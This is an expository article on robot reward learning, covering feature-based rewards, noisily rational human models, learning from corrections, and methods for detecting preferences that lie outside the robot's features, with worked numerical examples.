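# Human preferences outside a robot's features, and asking people for the missing ones

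## How a robot learns a person's preferences through features

In reward learning, a robot infers from a person's behaviour how she would like it to do a task. Designers need this method because they cannot specify every owner's wishes in advance, such as how she wants a household robot arm to move around her belongings. They therefore give the robot a way to score its own behaviour but leave part of the score unspecified, and the robot learns that part from the person's guidance.

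Many of these systems describe the robot's behaviour with a short, fixed list of quantities called features, such as the distance between its hand and a laptop. The robot learns only a weight for each feature, which represents how much it matters to the person. This can work well if the list covers what she cares about. If she cares about something else, no choice of weights can express it, and the robot may interpret her guidance as being about a feature on the list. Researchers have since built on the same basic methods to look for ways a robot could notice this problem and ask her for what is missing.

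### Scoring a movement

A recurring example in this research is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a seated person. Versions of it appear in experiments from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) to *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026).

The *state*, s, describes the scene at one instant, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the objects around it. A *trajectory*, τ, is the sequence of states that the arm passes through from start to goal. A *feature*, φ, is a function that takes a state and returns one number. Four features matter in the coffee task of Merker and colleagues: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance from the hand to the person, the height of the hand above the table, and how upright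 the cup is.

A feature can be a function of distance rather than the distance itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines its laptop feature as max{0, L − distance}, where L is the radius of a sphere around the laptop. The feature is zero outside the sphere and grows as the cup moves further inside. A robot that tries to keep it low will steer the cup out of the sphere but gain nothing by moving it further away. By choosing this formula, the designer has already decided much of what "keeping away from the laptop" can mean.

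Adding up a feature over all the states of a trajectory gives its total, Φ(τ). The *reward* of the trajectory is the weighted sum of these totals:

R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

The *weights*, θ, are the part of the score that the robot has to estimate. If the weight on distance to the laptop is positive, wide detours around it score well, and if the weight is zero, that distance doesn't affect the score. Once the robot has estimated θ, it searches for the trajectory with the highest reward and follows it.

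Each choice of θ is one complete guess about what the person wants. Together, these guesses make up the *hypothesis space*, the set of all reward functions the robot can consider, given its features and the rule for combining them.

### Why designers keep the list short

A robot could in principle learn a reward directly from the raw state, without hand-made features, but the raw state is large. In the experiments in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), it consisted of 27 position coordinates for the joints and objects, plus a matrix for the orientation of the hand. A neural network with these inputs can represent very many different reward functions that all fit what the person has shown so far.

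Suppose she guides the cup around the laptop once. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that the robot could also infer that she was keeping the cup upright or that she likes curved paths. To rule these out, it needs many more, varied demonstrations. With four features, though, it has only four numbers to learn. The robot gets "very little input" when a person pushes its arm mid-task and expects the rest of the movement to change. The 2021 paper gives this as the reason for the habit of using a small, hand-made set of features.

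An engineer can specify the features by hand. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, note that the robot can also learn them from data, or that a language model can propose them from a description of the task. In each case the robot has a finite list of features, which determines the rewards it can learn.

### Demonstrations, corrections and preference queries

A person can inform the robot about θ in several ways, and three of them matter most here.

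In a *demonstration*, she holds the robot's arm and guides the cup from start to goal, taking a wide path around the laptop. In a *correction*, the robot is already moving the cup toward the space above the keyboard, so she pushes the arm sideways and lets go. In a *preference query*, the robot shows her two trajectories, one close to the laptop and one further away, and she picks the one she prefers.

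*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes preference queries, demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options. In a preference query, the options are two trajectories that the robot shows the person, so it knows what they are. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. In a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and each push stands for the trajectory that results when the planned path bends to follow it. For demonstrations and corrections, the robot has to assume what the options were, and a wrong assumption can distort what it learns.

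*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much a robot can learn from each kind of input in an idealised setting where the teacher never errs. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights the most, because each one shows that the teacher favours it over all the alternatives, whereas a preference compares only two trajectories. With unlimited feedback, the order reversed and preferences narrowed the weights the most, since they can compare any two trajectories. The effort required of a real person also matters. Leading an arm through a whole task means attending to the laptop, the table and the tilt of the cup at once, while picking one of two options is easy.

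### Allowing for mistakes

People don't choose perfectly. A robot arm is awkward to steer, and someone who wants the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop may well take it past at 20. So researchers commonly use the *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better trajectories are more likely but never certain:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ(τ))

The robot turns the right-hand side into a probability by dividing it by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how closely the person's choices follow the reward. Jeon and colleagues argue for the exponential form by assuming only that her choices come, on average, within some margin of the best possible reward. The maximum-entropy distribution, which fits this assumption and adds as little else as possible, has this form, and a wider margin means a smaller β.

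In a preference query, β sets how reliably the person picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Suppose two trajectories run at the same height, and the wider one earns exactly one unit more reward because it stays further from the laptop. At β = 0, the person picks at random and chooses the wider path half the time. At β = 2 she chooses it about 88% of the time, and at β = 10 more than 99.99%. In the limit as β goes to infinity, she always picks the better option, and her choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out any θ that ranks the other trajectory higher.

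Because β multiplies θ, doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the length of θ. Bobu and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their 2020 paper by allowing only weight vectors of length one.

### Updating the weights

The robot begins with a prior, P(θ), which spreads probability over the possible weights. After it observes a choice τ, it applies Bayes' rule:

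P(θ | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) P(θ)

The robot raises the probability of the weights that made the person's choice likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The designer usually fixes β at one value, though some later methods estimate it from the input.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the person answering the query above, each with a probability of 50%. Under the first, she cares only about distance to the laptop. Under the second, she cares only about height above the table, which is the same for both paths, so she is equally likely to pick either. She picks the wider path. With β = 2, that choice has a probability of 88% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises to about 64%. If she gives the same answer to a second query of this kind, it rises to 76%. If she had mistakenly picked the closer path the first time,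 it would have dropped to 19%, though later answers could have raised it again. With an unlimited β, that one mistake would have ruled out the first hypothesis permanently, which is a practical reason not to assume a perfect teacher.

The sum over all the options is too large to compute for real trajectories. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues approximated it in 2020 with 1,500 sampled trajectories and tested only a finite grid of weights. They had time for this because the calculation ran after the person had finished. The robot has to process a correction more quickly, because the arm is still moving and the person expects it to respond.

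### Learning from a push

Bajcsy and colleagues found a shortcut that has become a standard update for corrections. The robot first works out which trajectory the push implies. It keeps the start and the goal where they are, shifts the path at the point of contact, and bends the neighbouring stretches smoothly to match. It then compares the corrected trajectory with the planned one, feature by feature:

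new θ = old θ + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The weight on a feature goes up if the corrected path has more of that feature and down if it has less. The constant α sets the size of the step.

The rule follows from the noisily rational model after some approximation. Instead of a full distribution over θ, the robot keeps only its single best estimate. It looks for weights that give the corrected trajectory as much more reward than the planned one as possible, and it pays a penalty for moving far from the weights it already has. Written out, it maximises

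θ·(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − old θ‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the update. This version omits β, which amounts to fixing it at 1, so α alone determines how strongly the robot reacts to a push.

This example of one learning step uses invented numbers. The robot learns weights for two features, horizontal distance to the laptop and height above the tabletop, and both weights start at zero. A separate, fixed penalty on path length makes it plan a straight line. The table gives the hand's position at five points along the path, in metres.

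| | Planned path | Total Φ | Corrected path | Total Φ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 2.1 | +0.4 |
| Height above table | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.24, 0.28, 0.30 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

With α = 0.5, the laptop weight becomes 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the height weight becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. On these two features, the corrected path now scores 0.35 and the planned one 0.265. The robot will choose the detour as long as the penalty for the extra path length is less than the difference, 0.085. The negative height weight also makes the robot slightly favor carrying the cup low. She may have meant that, or her hand may have just dipped as she pushed, but the rule treats both changes as intended.

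This update lets one push alter the rest of the robot's movement. In a simulation from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot with this update avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. A second robot bent its path in the direction of each push without learning any weights, and it needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

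Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the rule with ten people and a real robot arm. Participants pushed the arm to make it hold a cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table, or keep the cup away from a laptop. They did the same tasks with an arm that yielded to each push and then returned to its original plan. They pushed less, and for less time, when the arm learned. On a seven-point scale for whether the robot understood what they wanted, the learning arm averaged 5.1 and the other 1.7, but participants did not find the learning arm easier to predict.

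These differences are large, but the test conditions were favourable. The experimenters chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand. For each task, they gave the robot two features, its speed and the feature the person had to correct. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can adjust its weights in response to a person's pushes when it already has the right feature, but it was not meant to test what happens when that feature is missing.

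Bajcsy and colleagues say openly that they take the relevant features for each task as given. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observe that a designer who chooses a class of reward functions makes the same assumption, by supposing that the person's true preferences lie within it. Keeping a full probability distribution over θ does not remove the assumption, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. Their probabilities add to one whatever the person does, so if every θ explains her input badly, the least bad still gains probability at the expense of the others.

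## What it means for a preference to lie outside the features

Suppose the robot has only two features, distance to the laptop and height above the table. It shows the person two paths for the coffee cup. At every moment the paths are equally high and equally far from the laptop, but one swings out over her lap and the other passes on the far side of the table. She picks the far side. The two paths have the same feature totals, so θ·Φ is the same for both whatever θ is, and no weights can express her preference.

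The robot can't learn anything from her answer either. Under the noisily rational model, each path has a probability of 50% for every θ and every β, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the same factor and leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged, no matter how many times she answers the query.

The robot in this example has a *missing feature*, an aspect of behaviour that the person cares about but that no feature in the set expresses. Here it is the cup's distance from her body. A careful designer would probably have thought of this one, but would usually still miss others. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which economists expect to be incomplete because covering every case is too costly or impossible, and because some relevant information only becomes available later. By the same reasoning, designers usually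 can't write a complete reward function and should plan for an incomplete one.

### Testing several choices together

Most pairs of trajectories differ in at least one known feature, which gives the robot something to work with. For each choice, let

d = Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)

Weights θ fit the choice if θ·d > 0, meaning the preferred trajectory earns more reward. Suppose for now that the person never makes a mistake. Then her preferences can lie within the hypothesis space only if a single θ satisfies θ·d > 0 for all her choices.

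Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about linear inequalities, gives the exact condition. Such a θ exists unless there are numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, none negative and at least one positive, for which

λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₙdₙ = 0

A combination like this rules out every θ. If some θ fitted all the choices, multiplying it by the left-hand side would give a positive number, but multiplying it by the right-hand side gives zero.

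The other direction has a geometric explanation. If each d is a point, the weighted averages of these points form a shape. When no combination cancels, this shape does not contain the origin, and the coordinates of the point in the shape closest to the origin are weights that fit every choice.

A single choice with a non-zero d always passes this test, because the robot can set θ equal to d, and d·d is positive. Suppose the robot has no feature for the tilt of the cup, and a person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright. Her hand drops two centimetres as she does so. Height is the only known feature that changes, so the robot can explain the corrected path by wrongly concluding that she wants the cup lower. Comparing that one path with the planned one cannot prove that a feature is missing unless none of the known features change.

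Two choices conflict only if their differences point in exactly opposite directions or one of the differences is zero. Conflicts are easier to produce with three choices. In this invented example, the person always picks the path that stays further from her body, a distance the robot cannot measure.

| Choice | Distance to laptop, preferred minus rejected | Height, preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
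| 1 | +10 cm | +10 cm |
| 2 | −10 cm | +10 cm |
| 3 | 0 cm | −10 cm |

Any two of these choices are compatible. A positive weight on height alone explains choices 1 and 2, weights of (2, −1) explain choices 1 and 3, and weights of (−2, −1) explain choices 2 and 3. But no weights explain all three, because the first difference plus the second plus twice the third is zero.

With more features, a robot can fit more choices before a conflict appears. If the differences are linearly independent, no combination of them can cancel, so a robot with four features can fit any four such choices, whatever the person's real reasons. Bobu and colleagues make the similar point in their 2020 paper that some hypothesis may explain each input taken alone, and that it becomes clear only after much more input that none explains them all.

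A demonstration can fail sooner because it contains many choices. The person preferred her path to every other path she could have shown, and each rejected path has its own d. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with three actions whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Someone who picks the middle action prefers it to both others, which gives differences of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These sum to zero, so no θ makes the middle action strictly best.

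The test assumes that the person makes no mistakes when choosing. A single mistaken choice can produce a set of differences that cancels even when the robot has every relevant feature. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that no feature is missing, especially when the person has made few choices.

### Wrong combinations and harmless gaps

Choices can also fail the test even when the robot measures everything the person cares about. Suppose she likes the cup to stay about 30 cm from the laptop, because closer risks a spill and further puts the cup out of reach. The robot shows her three paths that stay 10, 30 and 50 cm from the laptop. She prefers 30 to 10, a difference of +20, and 30 to 50, a difference of −20, so her choices fail the test because the differences sum to zero.

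The problem here is how the robot combines its features. Under a linear reward, more distance is either always better or always worse. The designer can fix this by adding the square of the distance as another feature. If x is the distance in centimetres, weights of 60 on x and −1 on x² give a reward of 60x − x², which is highest at x = 30.

x² is a new feature in the formula, but the robot can calculate it from a distance it already measures, so nobody has to identify a new aspect of the task. If the missing aspect is the person's lap, no formula based on laptop distance and height will supply it.

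Adding up a feature over time can hide a preference in the same way. A path that passes the laptop at 10 cm and then at 50 cm has the same total distance as one that stays at 30 cm both times, even though the robot measured different distances at each instant. A stricter test compares two trajectories that match in every known feature at every instant. If the person still prefers one, no combination of the known features can distinguish them, so a feature is missing. The two paths in the opening example meet both conditions.

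(A robot may also have the right feature but in a badly taught form, which needs a different repair.)

Some missing features do no harm. Suppose the person always sits behind her laptop, and on every route the robot can take, the cup is exactly 40 cm further from her than from the laptop. If her true weights are 0.8 on distance to the laptop and 0.6 on distance to herself, a robot with only the laptop feature can use a weight of 1.4 and rank all its routes correctly. The extra 40 cm adds the same amount to every route of the same duration, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A missing feature is harmless as long as it equals a weighted sum of the known features plus a constant on every trajectory the robot has to choose between. If the person moves her chair, the two distances may no longer differ by a constant, and a weight of 1.4 no longer reliably gives the correct ranking.

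Bobu and colleagues came across a version of this in 2020, when they asked 12 people to guide a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. From one starting position, some paths that avoided the person also stayed well clear of the laptop. When the robot learned from one of these paths, it strongly favoured the hypothesis that only the laptop mattered. It would probably have repeated that movement quite well, but nothing it had learned would have made it avoid a person sitting somewhere else.

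### How much the robot can lose

The loss from a missing feature can range from nothing to nearly everything. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) defines a way to measure it for a learner that imitates a teacher. The true reward is a weighted sum of features φ, whose weights form a vector θ* of length one. The learner observes only Aφ, where A is a matrix called the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest.

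The learner tries to behave so that its totals for the features it observes match the teacher's. (Haug and colleagues use expected totals and give later states less weight, which doesn't change the argument.) It may match them perfectly and still differ from the teacher in the features it cannot observe. The *teaching risk* measures how much that can matter:

ρ = max θ*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

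Here v is a change in the feature totals that the learner cannot detect, and ρ is the largest effect that one unit of such a change can have on the true reward. ρ is also the length of the part of θ* that lies in the hidden directions. It is 0 if the learner can express the true reward exactly and 1 if nothing the learner observes affects the reward.

In one example, the true weights are 0.8 on distance to the laptop and 0.6 on distance to the person, and the robot observes only distance to the laptop. The changes hidden from the robot have the form (0, v₂), with v₂ between −1 and 1, so the teaching risk is 0.6. If the robot observed only distance to the person, the risk would be 0.8.

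When the learner matches the observed totals perfectly, the teaching risk limits the difference in true reward:

|θ*·(Φ(teacher) − Φ(learner))| ≤ ρ ‖Φ(teacher) − Φ(learner)‖

Suppose the teacher's path has totals of 2.0 for the laptop and 2.5 for the person, and the robot finds a path with totals of 2.0 and 1.0. The robot treats this as a perfect imitation because the paths match on the laptop, the only feature it has. The teacher's path has a true reward of 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.1, and the robot's has 2.2. The loss of 0.9 equals the teaching risk of 0.6 times the hidden difference of 1.5, which is the largest loss the bound allows.

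Haug and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect imitation. If the observed totals differ by less than ε, the difference in true reward is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρD

D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two behaviours. The number σ(A) describes how much A shrinks the differences that the learner observes, and it equals 1 in the example. Better or more demonstrations can reduce ε, but the learner needs another feature to reduce the second term.

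A perfect demonstration can even be a poor choice, because a worse one may give the teacher a better guarantee of how well the learner will do. Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy (a rule for which way to move from each cell) goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. But going left and alternating between the first two cells looks the same to the learner, and it earns a true reward equal in size to the teacher's but negative. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst policy the learner can confuse with hers alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which loses much less.

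Haug and colleagues propose a greedy rule for choosing which feature to teach. From a fixed set of teachable features, the teacher picks the one that lowers the teaching risk the most, lets the learner train, and repeats. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and the learner observes only the first feature, so the risk is 0.8. Teaching the second feature lowers the risk to 0.48, while teaching the third lowers it only to 0.64, so the teacher picks the second. If she could teach a single feature that adds the second and third together, the risk would drop to about 0.11. A combined feature can therefore be more useful to teach than any of the separate aspects she has in mind.

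They tested the rule on 100 simulated grids, with 70 teachable features each. It did significantly better than teaching features at random, and almost as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's training for each candidate. In other simulations, the learner's performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Learners often did well at fairly high risk too, so the bound is too pessimistic for many tasks. This is expected, because the risk doesn't depend on which trajectories are possible. In the example with the laptop and the chair, the risk is 0.6 and the actual loss is zero.

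The risk also depends on the units. If the robot measured distance to the person in units one tenth as large, the second weight would also be one tenth as large, and after rescaling θ* to length one the risk would fall from 0.6 to about 0.07. The task would be the same and D would grow to compensate, so the teaching risk is only meaningful alongside the range of the features.

For a household robot, a bigger obstacle is that calculating ρ requires knowing both θ* and A. The robot does not know the true weights, and the person is unlikely to know the robot's features. The greedy rule describes what a good new feature would achieve, but not how the robot and the person could find one.

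### When the robot optimises hard

A robot that imitates a teacher at least stays close to the teacher in the features it observes. A robot that plans for itself searches for gains in those features, and it may sacrifice anything its reward leaves out to get them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how bad the results can be.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The robot is given a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising the proxy's value as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

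Suppose the cup has to pass through an 80 cm gap between the laptop and the person, so moving it away from one moves it closer to the other. Let her utility be √x + √y, where x and y are the cup's distances in centimetres from the laptop and from her. Passing halfway gives her a utility of about 12.6. A robot that has only the laptop feature moves the cup from the halfway path all the way to her side, which lowers her utility to about 8.9.

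Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. First, for each level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

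Problems typically meet the compactness condition because of diminishing returns. The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, every additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The cup in the gap doesn't meet the second condition, because its distance from the person can't go below zero. Her loss is real but limited, and the same is probably true of many single movements by a robot arm. The theorem suits systems that optimise for a long time and have plenty of room to trade one thing for another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system that optimises ad revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and community well-being. In their calculation, total utility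 rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose. One concern in the meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), was how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the robot could keep all the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in the proxy would be a real gain. They admit this is difficult, because the list of attributes to protect is unknown and probably long. The other remedy is for the person to update the proxy as the robot works, each time including the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources. Her utility is then guaranteed to improve until the attributes at the cut-off matter equally, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources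 or change the world faster than she can react. This second result is a theoretical case for letting the list of features change during use.

### Too few features or too many

A designer who isn't sure what matters may leave out a feature that does or include one that doesn't. Milli and colleagues simulated both mistakes. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and she sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates θ from her orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate, even if it isn't the one she ordered. With the right features this works well, because the robot can learn what she wants from many orders and then overrule an occasional wrong one.

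Milli and colleagues compared this robot with one that always obeys. When the learning robot had superfluous features, it still did better than the obedient one, and over time it gained the largest advantage possible. When it lacked features, it could do worse than the obedient robot, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. This is partly because it never carries out an order unless some θ makes that order best, and with features missing, a sensible order may not be best under any θ.

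Gordan's theorem helps explain why a missing feature can stop the robot from fitting a set of choices, while a superfluous one cannot. Each additional feature adds one more number to every d, so a combination that used to cancel now has to cancel in that number too.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of extra features. But the person in their simulation gives many orders, while a real person may push a robot arm only once or twice. With so little input, every extra feature adds another possible explanation for what she did, which is why designers keep the list short. The simulation shows that extra features are safer in the long run, but not how many a robot should have when it has only two pushes to learn from.

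They also used their analysis to design a simple check for missing features. The robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the θ, limited in length, that makes the orders most probable. A robot with this estimate carries out the first order it receives whenever some θ makes that order best. So they have the robot obey for the first ten rounds and work out, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action given that order alone. If it disagrees too often, it assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

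### Why a full distribution does not help

A robot that keeps a probability for every θ doesn't detect the problem either. Bayes' rule only ranks the hypotheses, and Bobu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind never check whether any hypothesis is right.

Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses equally probable, and the person then does something that has a probability of 2% under the first and 1% under the second. Both explain it poorly, but Bayes' rule raises the first hypothesis to 67% and lowers the second to 33%. Probabilities of 80% and 40% would have given the same result, because the rule divides by the total and so discards how well the hypotheses explained the action overall. After ten such actions, the robot is 99.9% sure of a hypothesis that gave each of them a probability of only 2%.

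So a narrow distribution doesn't show that the robot has the features it needs. A wide one is only weak evidence that a feature is missing, because the person may just have said little so far. In the example with her lap, the distribution stays as wide as it started, however many times she answers.

Cautious planning doesn't solve this. The robot could choose the path that does well on average across its hypotheses, or the one that does best under the least favourable of them. But in that example, whether the cup passes over her lap doesn't affect a path's score under any hypothesis, so taking all of them into account gives the robot no reason to avoid her lap.

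### Does the raw state leave anything out?

One objection is that the designer could drop the list of features and let a neural network learn the reward from the raw state. There would then be no feature set for a preference to lie outside.

For many preferences, the objection is correct. The distance to the person, the height of the cup and its tilt can all be computed from the positions and orientations of the objects. A sufficiently flexible network can represent a preference about any of them, including one for a middle distance, even if the designer didn't think of it beforehand.

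However, the network can only use what the state records. A state made up of positions and orientations doesn't include the temperature of the coffee, or whether a vase is porcelain or plastic. If the robot carries a scalding cup and then a cold one along the same path, the recorded states are identical, so every function of those states gives both movements the same reward. But the person may well want more distance when the cup is scalding. This is the same problem as with the two paths, except that the missing information is now absent from the sensor data instead of the features. Bobu and colleagues use the example of someone who wants the robot to treat fragile objects with care when it has no model of fragility, and they stress that even complex models may not cover everything. A camera would help to tell porcelain from plastic, since they often look different, but it would help less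 with temperature.

The other difficulty is that many rewards fit the same evidence. If the laptop was on the left side of the table in every demonstration, then "stay away from the laptop" and "stay on the right side of the table" explain the person's behaviour equally well, but they lead to different behaviour as soon as she moves the laptop. With enough parameters, a network can fit nearly any set of error-free choices between trajectories it can tell apart, so a good fit is only weak evidence that it has learned what she meant.

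A flexible model can also hide the problem it is supposed to solve. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the more a hypothesis space can express, the more often the robot will find a tolerable explanation for input that is really about something else, and mistake the remaining mismatch for a little noise. They think only a lot more input from the person can correct this.

Even when the state is complete, small errors in the learned reward can have large effects. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy reward gives a little credit for reaching an intermediate goal that is only useful as a step towards the real one. The policy with the highest average proxy reward then stays at the intermediate goal.

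In 2021, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tested how much these difficulties matter for a robot arm given a few minutes of human input. They compared learning from the raw state with learning from features that people had taught the robot.

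## Measuring how well the known features explain a person's input

Before a robot can ask about a missing feature, it has to detect that one may be missing. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well the robot's hypotheses explain a person's input overall, which is information that Bayes' rule discards. For each hypothesis, the robot works out how close the person's input is to the best she could have done if that hypothesis were true. If her input looks far from optimal under every hypothesis, she may care about something outside the robot's hypothesis space.

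The noisily rational model already has a parameter, β, that can express how well the known features explain a person's input. Designers usually fix β in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards still require this, and that a wrong value can bias what the robot learns. Bobu and colleagues instead let the robot estimate β from the input. The estimate is high if some reward in the hypothesis space makes the input look nearly optimal, and low if the input looks close to random under every reward in that space.

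### Predicting where people walk

Researchers first used an estimated β in this way to predict how pedestrians move. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a small drone that has to cross a room without hitting a person. The drone models her as walking straight to a known goal. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities as she moves, giving older observations less weight.

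While she walks straight, high values of β become more likely and the drone predicts her position precisely. If she swerves, low values become more likely, the predictions spread out and the drone leaves her more room. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" because a swerve may have a good reason that the drone's model leaves out.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying around the person in each one. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the drone's model, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from the person than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and it reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

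In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to a robot moving among several people, and run the predictions on a graphics processor at 125 Hz. In their example of a shopper in a grocery store, the robot considers three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1.5) together with the items she might be heading for.

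A robot that learns preferences faces a similar problem, but it has to infer a set of weights instead of a destination. It also acts on what it infers, so a wrong explanation can change how it does the task from then on.

### Estimating the weights and β together

For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues have the robot keep a probability for every pair of θ and β. After a demonstration τ, it updates them all with Bayes' rule:

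P(θ, β | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) P(θ, β)

Here P(τ | θ, β) comes from the noisily rational model. A pair (θ, β) with a high β gains a lot of probability if the demonstration is among the best trajectories for that θ, and loses a lot if it isn't.

Since every θ has length one, the robot can compare values of β across hypotheses. It looks for the likeliest β under each θ and raises a flag if all of these values are below a threshold ε:

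for every θ, argmax P(β | θ, τ) < ε, where the maximum is over β

A single θ with a high β is enough to prevent the flag. After a flag, the robot might stop and ask the person what she meant, or it might ignore the input and carry on. (For corrections, the full calculation is too slow, and Bobu and colleagues use a faster approximation.)

### An example with four trajectories

In this invented example, the robot has two features, each with a best possible value of zero. The first becomes more negative as the cup spends more time near the laptop, and the second becomes more negative as the robot carries the cup higher above the table. The robot considers four trajectories.

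| Trajectory | Laptop feature | Height feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −3 |

A keeps clear of the laptop but goes high, while B stays low but passes close to the laptop. C is a compromise, and D does worst on both features.

The robot considers three weight vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and two values of β, 0.1 and 3. That makes six pairs, each with a prior probability of 1/6. Under θ = (1, 0), the rewards of the four trajectories are 0, −2, −1 and −3. With β = 3, their exponentials are 1, 0.0025, 0.0498 and 0.0001, which add up to 1.0524, so A has a probability of 1/1.0524, or about 0.95. The table gives the results for all six pairs when the person demonstrates A and when she demonstrates D.

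| θ | β | Probability of A | Posterior after A | Probability of D | Posterior after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.950 | 0.457 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.340 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.114 | 0.214 | 0.340 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.1 | 0.266 | 0.128 | 0.201 | 0.319 |

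After A, the most likely pair is θ = (1, 0) and β = 3, with a probability of about 0.46. The robot concludes that she probably wants the cup kept away from the laptop and that this preference explains her demonstration well. With a threshold of 1, it raises no flag.

Now suppose she demonstrates D because it is the only path that keeps the cup away from her body. The robot doesn't measure that distance. Over 99.9% of the probability then lies on β = 0.1, spread almost evenly over the three weight vectors. The most likely β is 0.1 for each vector, so the robot raises the flag.

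Estimating β also limits what the robot learns from a demonstration it can't explain. Suppose D's features were (−2.5, −3.5), making it slightly better on the laptop than on height. With β fixed at 3, this small difference would raise the probability of θ = (1, 0) from 33% to 85%. With β estimated, the probability would rise only to 35%, because such differences have little effect at β = 0.1.

### What the estimate measures

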